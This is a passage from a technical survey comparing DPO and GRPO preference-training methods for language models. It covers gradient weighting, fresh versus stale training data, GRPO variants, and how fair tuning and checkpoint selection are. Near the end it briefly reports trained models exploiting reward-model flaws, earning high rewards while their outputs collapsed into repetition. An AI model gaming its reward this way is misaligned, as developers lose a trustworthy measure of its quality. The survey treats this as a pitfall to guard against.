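The two updates point in exactly the same direction only at the start. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO gives a pair with a margin of 0 a weight of 0.05 and a pair with a margin of 4 a weight of 0.0018, so the first pair counts 28 times as much. GRPO's weight depends on how many answers were correct, not on the margin. Both updates are still positive combinations of pairwise directions, but they can point in quite different ways.

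Long answers can reach a margin of 4 after small changes. If both answers have 400 tokens, the margin reaches 4 when the average log-probability per token rises by 0.05 in the preferred answer and falls by 0.05 in the rejected one. GRPO's clipping also limits updates, but it measures each token's change in probability from the model that generated the batch, so the limit resets with every batch. DPO measures change from the reference model, so if that model stays frozen, the margin accumulates over the whole run.

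Some evidence suggests that weighting matters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proposes ConSPO, which compares each correct answer with all the wrong ones and gives more weight to wrong answers that the model does not yet separate well from the correct one. On a 1.5B model, replacing this weighting with GRPO's kind lowered the average score on seven math tests from 44.4 to 42.7. The paper attributes the difference to ConSPO's sensitivity to the current gap between answers. However, this sensitivity seems small under ConSPO's settings, where two wrong answers whose average log-probability per token differs by 0.5 would receive weights only 5% apart. ConSPO also gives hard prompts more weight relative to easy ones than GRPO does, which could explain the gain equally well.

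Unlike the standard DPO loss, the original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 400 tokens and an advantage of −1. GRPO then pushes each token of the wrong answer down a quarter as strongly as it pushes each token of the correct answer up, while DPO gives the tokens of both answers equal weight. As a result, even the first updates of the two methods can point in different directions.

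DPO with one random pair has the same expected first update as GRPO on the full group, but the update varies more from sample to sample because it leaves out the other answers. Pairing the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores instead also changes the update's expected direction. With only two rollouts, the size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 give +1 and −1, as do rewards of 1 and 0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a similar result for large groups when only two different answers are possible.

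### When does DPO maximize reward?

In an older result, Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the reward objective with a KL penalty, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO and GRPO should arrive at the same best policy. This depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that raters sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward.

That assumption fails when a checker determines the labels. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the correct answer should win 73% of comparisons, but a trainer who builds pairs from a checker always labels it as preferred. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, GRPO's success rate converges to a fixed point above that of the reference model.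 The theory behind DPO therefore gives little reason to expect both methods to produce the same final model on math problems, even though their first updates agree.

The reference model may cause trouble as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches KL-penalized reward training only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

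for every pair. With a reward difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the condition fails if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than 10 in log-probability. DPO can then lower its loss while the model still prefers the worse response.

That danger is real, but the condition does not clearly separate the two methods. When the condition fails, the best policy under the KL-penalized reward also prefers the worse response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, that same policy still minimizes the DPO loss. The condition seems more useful as a test of whether the penalty is too strong for a poor reference model. However, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) disputes that DPO's target is the distribution given in the original DPO paper.

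### GRPO is a family of methods

One variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits division by the standard deviation and by length, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. For right-or-wrong rewards, this changes the weight from $\sqrt{mn}/G$ to $mn/G^2$. For one, two and four correct answers out of eight, the new weights are 0.11, 0.19 and 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Researchers who switch variants without retuning the learning rate may therefore also change the size of the updates, although common optimizers such as Adam partly compensate.

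DAPO, another widely used variant, discards groups that give no signal and samples replacements. It also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, which gives long responses more weight than the original formula does. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), this token-level loss is now the standard "GRPO" loss in common software packages, including Hugging Face's TRL. Other variants, such as GSPO, calculate one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, which makes them more similar to DPO.

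Bay and Yearick simulated the first three versions on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting difficulty taken from Big-Math. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. DAPO improved fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Real language models share their parameters across prompts, so the simulation may not predict how they behave.

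In the ConSPO experiments on real models, the order was different. The table gives average scores on seven math tests, or four for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.3 | 31.9 | 29.8 |
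| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |

DAPO scored highest of the three on the smallest model and lowest on the other four, where Dr. GRPO, the lowest on the smallest model, scored highest. The paper reports each method's best result during training, and differences of a point or less could easily be random. For the smallest model, the paper also reports results for three newer variants, of which SAPO scored highest at 42.8. The 3.8-point gap between SAPO and Dr. GRPO is about as large as the biggest math gap between DPO and GRPO in Zeng and Huang's study, so the choice of variant can matter as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO.

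### Same direction, different results

Truong and colleagues use the shared gradient direction to argue that DPO can replace GRPO for training agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as web search. Their own results show that a shared direction does not guarantee similar performance. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO applied to whole task attempts scored below Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents, on all four tests in their comparison. On two tests of answering questions by search, DPO scored 61.6% against Flow-GRPO's 69.6% (Bamboogle) and 61.5% against 77.2% (2Wiki). It scored 21.3% against 33.1% on the agent test GAIA and 30.0% against 40.0% on AIME 2024.

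These runs did not isolate the loss either. To choose DPO's pairs, the researchers ranked four attempts by correctness, with small deductions for extra steps and tool calls, whereas Flow-GRPO's reward was based on correctness alone. Their DPO implementation also samples four new attempts per prompt from the current model, which gives up much of the saving they claim from avoiding repeated sampling. When they added comparisons between individual steps and gave more weight to difficult ones, their preference-based method overtook Flow-GRPO on all four tests, reaching 81.6% on Bamboogle and 50.0% on AIME 2024.

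## Does the gap come from the loss or from fresher data?

On present evidence, the gap comes mostly from fresher data. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model on math problems with each loss. When both used freshly sampled responses, their scores differed by less than a point, while offline DPO scored several points lower. But runs that generate new responses often refresh the reference model too, and that may matter as much as the responses. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained on old responses and matched online training on a chat test, mainly by refreshing the reference model.

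### Four runs instead of two

Separating the loss from the age of the data takes four runs.

| | Old responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | a: standard offline DPO | b: online DPO |
| GRPO loss | c: offline GRPO | d: standard GRPO |

Mohammadi and colleagues, Zeng and Huang, and Sinha and colleagues filled only a and d, which sit on one diagonal of the table. The gap between those two runs can be split in two ways:

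$$d - a = (b - a) + (d - b) = (c - a) + (d - c)$$

The first split changes the data and then the loss, and the second changes the loss first. They agree only if fresh responses help both losses equally. Suppose DPO scores 50 with old responses (a) and 55 with fresh ones (b), while GRPO scores 45 with old responses (c) and 55 with fresh ones (d). In the first split, changing the data adds 5 points and changing the loss adds none. In the second, changing the loss lowers the score by 5 points and changing the data adds 10. Both are correct, because old responses hurt GRPO more than DPO in this example, so the effect of changing the loss depends on the data.

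### Varying only the age of the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues filled three of the four cells. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took math problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. Removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems left 261,440, of which they set aside 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing.

The DPO runs on math used four synchronization intervals: s = ∞ (offline), 100, 10 and 1 (online). GRPO used only s = 1. In every DPO run, the responses came from some version of the model being trained. The runs differ in how old that version could be, and the offline run used the starting model throughout. The scores below are average accuracies over 50 sampled answers per problem, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

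| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO, s = ∞ | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

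A study with only the second and last rows would report that GRPO beats DPO by 4.4 points on Math500. The online DPO row separates the effect of fresher data from the effect of the loss. Going from offline to online DPO raises the score by 5.0 points (58.7 − 53.7), and going from online DPO to GRPO lowers it by 0.6 (58.1 − 58.7). On the NuminaMath test, fresher data raise the score by 3.2 points and the change of loss lowers it by 0.8. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, fresher data add 4.1 points and the change of loss adds 0.7, but the uncertainty is too large for either difference to mean much.

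DPO did as well with responses up to 100 updates old as with new ones at every update, and the three fresher DPO runs show no trend with s. Refreshing less often is useful in practice because, between refreshes, the generating model can write responses for many prompts in parallel while training continues.

The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates. Each update used 32 prompts, so the model went through the whole set about every 32 updates. Training with s = 100 proved too unstable, so the team used 10, 5 and 1 instead. All three DPO runs with fresher data beat offline DPO by more than 20 points on the chat test AlpacaEval under both LLM judges, and GRPO also scored far higher than offline DPO.

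Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO loses anything by using only two of the sampled responses. Their GroupDPO loss pairs every correct response with every wrong one and averages the DPO loss over all the pairs. This removes the noise from picking one pair at random, but it made no substantial difference to the results on math. Neither did adding the GRPO loss to GroupDPO at a scale of 0.01 or 0.001, though this was a fairly mild test. When four of eight responses are correct, the printed formulas give the GRPO term about 40% of the DPO term's weight at the first update with a scale of 0.01, and only 4% with 0.001.

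### What the 5.0 and the −0.6 contain

The estimate for the loss depends on how the team set up GRPO. On Math500, GRPO scored 55.7 with groups of four, 58.1 with groups of eight and 57.6 with groups of twelve. The team used the score for groups of eight. If they had tried only groups of four, the estimated effect of the loss would have been −3.0 points instead of −0.6. GRPO also ran with a much smaller $\beta$ and a fixed reference model, so the −0.6 includes the effects of those differences too.

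The 5.0 points for freshness have a similar problem, because they combine the effects of new responses and a refreshed reference model. On math, the semi-online and online DPO runs refreshed the reference model along with the generating model, while the offline run kept it fixed. The researchers refreshed it because, without this, online DPO's responses became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Short responses were more often correct early in training, and the model apparently carried that pattern too far. The chat runs are better evidence that new responses help by themselves, because the reference model stayed fixed in every run and the fresher runs still won easily.

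The standard errors come from repeated sampling of answers, apparently not from repeated training. They also seem too large to be errors of the reported averages. Fifty answers to each of 500 problems determine an average to within about 0.3 points, so errors of 1.1 to 1.6 look more like the spread between single passes through the test. A second training run with another seed could easily turn the −0.6 difference into a small lead for GRPO. It is less likely to remove the 5.0 difference, since GRPO and all three DPO runs with fresher data beat offline DPO on all three tests.

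Every run also used the same base model, and none trained GRPO offline. PPO can reuse slightly old responses because it corrects for the change in each token's probability. But the proof behind that correction assumes a separate advantage for each token, and GRPO gives a whole response one advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues considered the theory too unclear and left training GRPO on old data to future work.

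### The missing cell

Liu and colleagues did train GRPO on old data. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model called ArmoRM. For offline GRPO, they treated each stored pair of a preferred and a rejected response as a group of two. For online DPO and GRPO, they had the current model write eight responses to each prompt and kept the two that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. They sampled responses once every 1,024 prompts, or about every 32 updates.

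The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which measure how often a judge (here GPT-4.1) prefers the model's response to GPT-4-Turbo's, after correcting for length.

| | Old responses | Fresh responses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.07% | 24.96% | +6.89 |
| GRPO | 15.52% | 25.05% | +9.53 |
| GRPO's lead | −2.55 | +0.09 | |

DPO and GRPO tie when both train on fresh responses. The usual comparison, DPO on old responses against GRPO on fresh ones, would show GRPO 7 points ahead, but nearly all of that gap comes from the fresher data. GRPO is behind when both use old responses, which is weak evidence that it depends more on fresh data. Its gain from fresh responses is 2.6 points larger than DPO's, but the paper gives standard errors of about 1.3 points for similar models. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the 2.6-point difference has a standard error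 of about 2.7.

This comparison matches the data for the two losses more closely than any of the other studies, but to do so it limited GRPO to two responses per prompt and only their order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show GRPO at its best. Some settings also differed between the online and offline runs. Online DPO used half the learning rate of offline DPO, and online GRPO used a clipping range of 0.15, while offline GRPO needed 0.50.

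The wider clipping range makes sense because offline GRPO keeps the starting model in the denominator of the probability ratio $\rho$ throughout training. Clipping therefore limits how far a token's probability can move over the whole run, not just within one batch.

### Old responses with a new reference model

The main purpose of *Humanline* was to get the benefits of online training from stored data. Its method changes a loss such as DPO or GRPO in two ways.

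1. Every $k$ updates, the trainer copies the model's weights, as they were just before the update, into the reference model. For GRPO this means the model in the denominator of $\rho$.
2. The trainer clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss.

With these changes and the same stored responses, DPO rose from 18.07% to 24.82% and GRPO from 15.52% to 25.24%, about level with the online runs. Most of the gain came from refreshing the reference model. Clipping alone did no better than ordinary offline training, and refreshing alone closed only part of the gap. Offline GRPO with both changes took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

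Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. They argue that training should imitate this distorted view of what a model is likely to write, and they prove that GRPO's clipping is a special case of a sampling rule based on that view. They assume that a curve fitted to people's choices about money also describes how people perceive text, which they acknowledge may not hold.

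A simpler explanation seems to account for the main result. With a frozen reference model, a DPO pair loses weight as its margin grows, and offline GRPO reaches its clipping limit. Refreshing the reference model resets both, so the model keeps learning from the same pairs. It also lets the model move further from its starting point, since the loss then penalizes only recent movement. The method also worked on math, where a program checks the answers and human perception of probability plays no part. Liu and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still written in human language, but the simpler explanation doesn't depend on that.

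Old data were not always good enough. In a larger test, the team trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO on responses from two smaller models.

| Training of Gemma2-27B-Instruct | Responses by Llama3-8B | Responses by Gemma2-9B | Own fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 48.59% | 56.58% | 66.49% |
| Humanline DPO | 56.27% | 67.45% | Not reported |

The model scored 45.90% before training. After ordinary DPO, it scored 8 points higher when the training responses came from its smaller relative than when they came from Llama, although both sets were equally old. Studies that train DPO on whatever public pairs are available may therefore be measuring the effect of a poor match between the model and its data as well as the effect of the data's age. Liu and colleagues suggest checking how likely the stored responses are under the starting model. In a test on four equal parts of a dataset,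 the part with the least likely responses gave significantly worse results than the rest.

The match between humanline DPO and online DPO also depends on correcting win rates for length. Without that correction, the online Gemma model won 74.22% of comparisons and the best humanline Gemma model won 61.37%.

### How old can GRPO's responses be?

In a separate experiment on math, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in groups of eight. One run sampled new responses at every update. Another sampled 64 times as many responses but only every 64 updates, so both saw the same amount of data. The second run did significantly worse. With the humanline changes, it matched the fully online run, and both had a pass@1 of 59.3% on MATH500 after 1,600 updates. Refreshing the reference model at every update made this small model's training collapse, so the researchers refreshed it every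 12 to 24 updates.

DPO had no such trouble at s = 100 in Lanchantin and colleagues' math runs. Together, the two results again suggest that ordinary GRPO tolerates old responses less well than DPO with a refreshed reference model. But the base models, prompts and group sizes differed, and Liu and colleagues found that sampling GRPO's responses only every 32 updates did not hurt performance on chat. No study discussed here has tested this directly by running both losses at several values of s on one model.

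### DPO in rounds

Researchers were using DPO on new data before the current interest in GRPO. Liu and colleagues report that the online DPO of Guo and colleagues (2024) trained on samples from the latest version of the model and closed much but not all of the gap with PPO.

Another approach is to train in rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) had the model write several solutions to each question, paired solutions that reached the right final answer with ones that didn't, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with the improved model. The loss was DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Lanchantin and colleagues added this term to online and semi-online DPO and found no benefit. They think this is because the probability of correct solutions was not falling much without it.

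In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to roughly match models trained with reinforcement learning. Their model, trained in rounds with checked answers, averaged 48.2 on math tests, while three reinforcement-learning models averaged 48.8, 47.7 and 47.0. The training needed only one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Because this compares finished models, it is evidence that the whole recipe is competitive but little evidence about the loss. A single round of DPO helped Qwen2.5-7B but hardly helped Llama3.1-8B. However, Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run, which also used a single batch of pairs from the starting model, gained 6.3 points on Math500 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

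### Why fresh responses might help

One reason fresh samples may help is that they cover the errors the model makes now. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" with 112 in 20% of its attempts at the start of training, and offline DPO reduces that to 0.1%. Reducing it further can free at most another 0.1% of probability, whatever the loss. If the model has started to answer 96 more often, the stored preference pairs may not contain that mistake, but new samples will.

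*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that, in its tests, methods that sampled from the current model and pushed down the probability of some responses did better than offline methods. Online DPO and GRPO do both, which may be why their results are so close.

This explanation would fail where the model's errors hardly change during training, or where the stored data already contain them. It also requires a way to label the new errors correctly. And it is hard to reconcile with *Humanline*, where training on old responses, which contained no new errors, worked as well as training on fresh ones once the reference model was updated.

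Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that when developers train on human preferences, the reward model learns from the same comparisons that offline DPO could use directly. Its labels on new responses therefore can't add information about what people want. The paper proves that training directly on the comparisons and training through a reward model lead to the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

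In practice they did not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained Pythia models to summarize posts, changing only the training pairs and keeping the DPO loss, starting model, human comparisons and hyperparameters the same. In the "online" runs, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons picked the best and worst to form a training pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones.

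| Training of the 1.4B model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

In Swamy and colleagues' study, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model took as many updates as one pass of offline DPO and beat it by 6.4 points. As the paper describes it, the model wrote its summaries once, before the round of training. Lanchantin and colleagues would call that setting offline (s = ∞ in their scheme). Their offline run also used the model's own responses, yet it scored 5.0 points below online DPO on math. So although both studies compare "online" with "offline" DPO, Swamy and colleagues measured the value of using a model's own responses with new labels, while Lanchantin and colleagues measured the value of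 renewing the responses during training.

Swamy and colleagues explain this puzzle by arguing that checking is often easier than generating. A good judge of summaries can be a simpler function than a good writer of them, and neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from less data. On this account, the reward model learns the simple judge well, and training against it only has to consider language models that are best according to some simple judge, whereas offline DPO has to search among all possible language models. The paper reports that a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the writer.

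The theory predicts that online DPO's advantage should vanish where checking an output is as hard as generating it, and the paper tested this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which are not much harder to write than to judge. An added round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a hidden reference summary. Anyone who could predict that score would nearly have to know the reference, and could then write it down. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this test, compared with 0.354 for the offline model it started from. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

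The ROUGE-L test also counts somewhat against the first explanation, because new samples from the current model did not help. However, the learned reward model probably labeled the new samples poorly, and the stored pairs also came from the model itself, so they may already have covered most of its errors.

The argument about easy checking does not fully explain Lanchantin and colleagues' math results. In those runs, a program labeled the responses for both offline and online DPO using known answers. No reward model had to be learned from scarce human data, and each check of a new answer added information, yet online DPO still did better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* says that similar arguments apply to training with checkers, but for math the simpler explanation seems to be that online data covers the model's current errors. Both effects could help in a chat run with a learned reward model.

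A third idea is that training on a model's own samples favors solutions close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* found that models lose less of their earlier abilities with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, even when both methods reach the same accuracy on the new task. That comparison did not include DPO on stored pairs, and training on a model's own samples does not always prevent forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

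### When fresher is worse

Liu and colleagues found that online DPO gave better chat results when it sampled every 32 updates than when it sampled at every update (s = 1), so fresher data does not always help.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for caution: the choice of which responses to sample can change the trained model even when people's preferences stay the same. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, and show that similar problems arise with DPO. In IPO, the trained model's log-odds of writing one response rather than another grow with the difference in their average win rates against the responses the trainer samples. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 90%, and that B beats C in 85%. If the trainer samples all three equally often, A's average win rate is 8.3 percentage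 points above B's (counting a response as winning half the time against itself). If the trainer samples from a model that writes A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, the difference is 9.5 points. With a reference model that treats all three alike and a penalty weight of 0.1, this change in sampling raises the trained model's odds for A over B from 2.3 to 2.6.

One such step is harmless, but in online training the more concentrated model writes the next responses, and if it also becomes the next reference model, the effect builds up. Chen and colleagues prove that with a consistent ranking of responses, aggressive updates on mostly self-generated data can drive the model toward always giving the same answer. If preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model can swing back and forth without settling. They also identify settings that guarantee stable training.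 These settings depend on how much of the data comes from the current model and how far each round moves the reference model.

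## Were both methods tuned equally and given the same compute?

Researchers who compare DPO with GRPO seldom tune both methods equally or match their compute. One exception on tuning is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 training methods equal tuning budgets and found that DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. Unequal tuning alone can make two equally good methods differ by several points. Compute is harder to match because GRPO can appear to use 16 times as much as DPO or hardly any more, depending on the kind of DPO and on what researchers count.

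### The settings that matter

| Setting | Method | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Both | The model learns little within the budget | Responses degrade or collapse into repetition |
| Adam's epsilon | Both | Steps on very small gradients become erratic | Parameters with small gradients hardly move |
| β | DPO | The model drifts far from its reference | The loss flattens before the model has changed much |
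| Epochs | DPO | The model has not learned all it can from the pairs | The model overfits the pairs |
| Updates between reference refreshes | DPO | Nothing holds the model near its starting point | Pairs with large margins stop contributing |
| Group size | GRPO | Many groups give no signal | Each prompt costs more |
| KL coefficient | GRPO | The model drifts | The model stays close to where it started |
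| Clipping range | GRPO | Updates stop early | One batch can change the model too much |
| Batch size | GRPO | Updates are noisy | The model gets fewer updates from the same rollouts |

These settings also interact. Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO score on Math500 differed by 2.4 points between groups of four and groups of eight. But in a much larger study of reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried groups of 8 to 32 and found almost no difference when they adjusted the number of prompts to keep the total batch the same.

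### Why identical settings are not equal treatment

The DPO and GRPO losses produce gradients of different sizes, so using the same learning rate for both does not make the comparison fair. In the earlier example with four correct answers out of eight, GRPO's first update had ten times the weight of DPO's, so under plain gradient descent its first step would be ten times as large.

Most of this difference disappears with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the divisor, which can bring the difference back. Suppose epsilon is $10^{-8}$ and a parameter's gradient is steady at $10^{-8}$ under GRPO and $10^{-9}$ under DPO. Each step is then 50% of the learning rate under GRPO but 9% under DPO. Khatri and colleagues set epsilon to $10^{-15}$ to avoid losing small gradients this way.

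Batch sizes are even easier to misread. A DPO batch of 16 normally means 16 pairs from 16 prompts. A GRPO batch of 512 could mean 512 prompts or 512 rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, 512 rollouts come from only 64 prompts. In one pass through 4,096 prompts, the model would get 256 updates with 16 prompts per batch, 64 with 64 prompts and 8 with 512. A learning rate that suits 256 updates would probably leave the model almost unchanged after 8.

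Mohammadi and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, and Sinha and colleagues gave GRPO twice DPO's rate. Either choice could be fair if each method ran near its own best rate, but we can't tell whether it did from a single rate per method.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models at several penalty strengths ($\beta$) between 0.01 and 0.09 and plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. With such a plot, readers can compare two methods at the same KL divergence, even if a $\beta$ of 0.05 means something different in each.

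Tuning matters for negative results too. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied how well language models predict survey answers from people in 59 countries. Training on preferences brought no systematic gain in accuracy and didn't make accuracy more equal between countries. Preferences may not help with this task, but unsuitable training settings could produce the same result. Only results at several settings can separate the two explanations.

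### The advantage of trying more settings

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each across reasonable settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers who keep the best score can expect the following.

| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 |

A team that tries 27 settings for its own method and one for the baseline would report a lead of 4 points on average, even if its method were no better. In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, GRPO led offline DPO on Math500 by a similar margin, 4.4 points. In practice, the baseline usually runs with published default settings, which are likely to be better than a random choice but were tuned for a different model and dataset. Apart from noise in the test, an untuned baseline can't score above its true best,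 so the error always favors the method that was tuned more.

Giving both methods the same number of trials can still favor the one with fewer settings. Trying every combination of three values takes 27 runs for three settings and 243 for five. According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer reinforcement-learning algorithms often have more settings than the ones they replace, so a fixed number of trials covers less of their range. Repeating each trial with several seeds multiplies the number of runs again, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

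*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms were sensitive to only one to three settings. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari games, but on other tasks the most important setting often changed with the dataset and was not always the one researchers usually emphasize. The runs did not involve language models, but they suggest that researchers should run a small trial to find out which settings matter before they spend the rest of the budget.

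### A comparison with equal tuning budgets

Spangher and colleagues started every run from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on the task. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding helpfully and harmlessly in conversation. For each method, they tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of a KL penalty in the reward, and a setting specific to the method. That last setting was the group size (10, 20 or 50) for GRPO and a regularization weight for DPO. They chose the settings after long discussions with the methods' original authors. The project took more than 3,500 training runs.

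This comparison used online DPO, so both methods learned from responses generated during training. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's.

| Task | Judge | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2B | 62% | 65% |
| Summaries | 7B | 69% | 75% |
| Conversation | 2B | 67% | 63% |
| Conversation | 7B | 69% | 68% |

GRPO was ahead on summaries and DPO on conversation. With 200 prompts per comparison, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, so even the 6-point gap could be chance. The judges were also right only about 70% of the time, by the paper's estimate. The near tie between GRPO and DPO agrees with the results for fresh data from Lanchantin and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. The gaps between other methods were much larger. For example, deep Q-networks,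 an older algorithm, won only 35% of the summary comparisons under the 7B judge.

The study repeated its search in three setups, because it trained the summary models with two different rewards. In all three, both DPO and GRPO did best at the lowest learning rate on the grid, $10^{-7}$, so an even lower rate might have worked better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns about sweeps that may have missed the best performance, and this could be one. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee that either method reached its best performance.

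Spangher and colleagues conclude that the best models tended to need little KL regularization, which may hold across all 17 methods but doesn't fit DPO and GRPO well. DPO did best with the highest KL weight in two of the three setups, and GRPO never did best with the lowest. The best value of DPO's own regularization weight, which the paper also calls $\beta$, was zero in two setups. Since the standard DPO loss can't train with a $\beta$ of zero, this weight must do something else in their implementation, and the recommended value won't work in ordinary DPO software.

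The paper lists the best settings but not the scores for the other settings, so readers can't tell how much a poor choice would lower each method's score. Its examples of failed training suggest that the drop can be large. One model, asked for a summary, repeated the fragment "increa" over and over.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* put DPO-like methods into one framework and gave them all the same parameter to tune. Performance depended most on whether a method compared a better answer directly with a worse one or scored each answer separately, and less on the exact score it used. GRPO is not a DPO-like method, but the result shows that differences attributed to a particular loss can shrink when methods are tuned equally.

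### Which checkpoint did the researchers keep?

A training run produces many checkpoints, or versions of the model, and researchers must choose which to test. Mohammadi and colleagues kept the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but that loss can be a poor guide to quality. Suppose an early checkpoint orders 90% of the validation pairs correctly, with a margin of 1, and the rest incorrectly, with a margin of −1. A later checkpoint orders 95% correctly, with a margin of 2, and the rest incorrectly, with a margin of −8. Those few large errors raise the later checkpoint's average loss to 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the early one, so the rule would keep the early checkpoint. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs ordered correctly measures whether the model's own answers are correct.

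Choosing by reward has the opposite problem, because GRPO trains directly on the reward and a high-reward checkpoint may be exploiting flaws in the reward model. Spangher and colleagues picked the best runs by combining reward with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text, before they calculated win rates. They acknowledge that some models earned artificially high rewards after their outputs had collapsed into repetition.

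Even with a sensible measure, researchers can pick the wrong checkpoint if the test problems are too similar to the training data. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising after accuracy on outside tests stopped improving. A researcher who relied on the held-out problems would keep the last checkpoint, but might choose a much earlier one based on the outside tests.

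In the ConSPO experiments, each method's reported score was its best during training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. To compare DPO and GRPO fairly, researchers need to choose from the same number of checkpoints for each method, using the same measure and problems that aren't in the final test.

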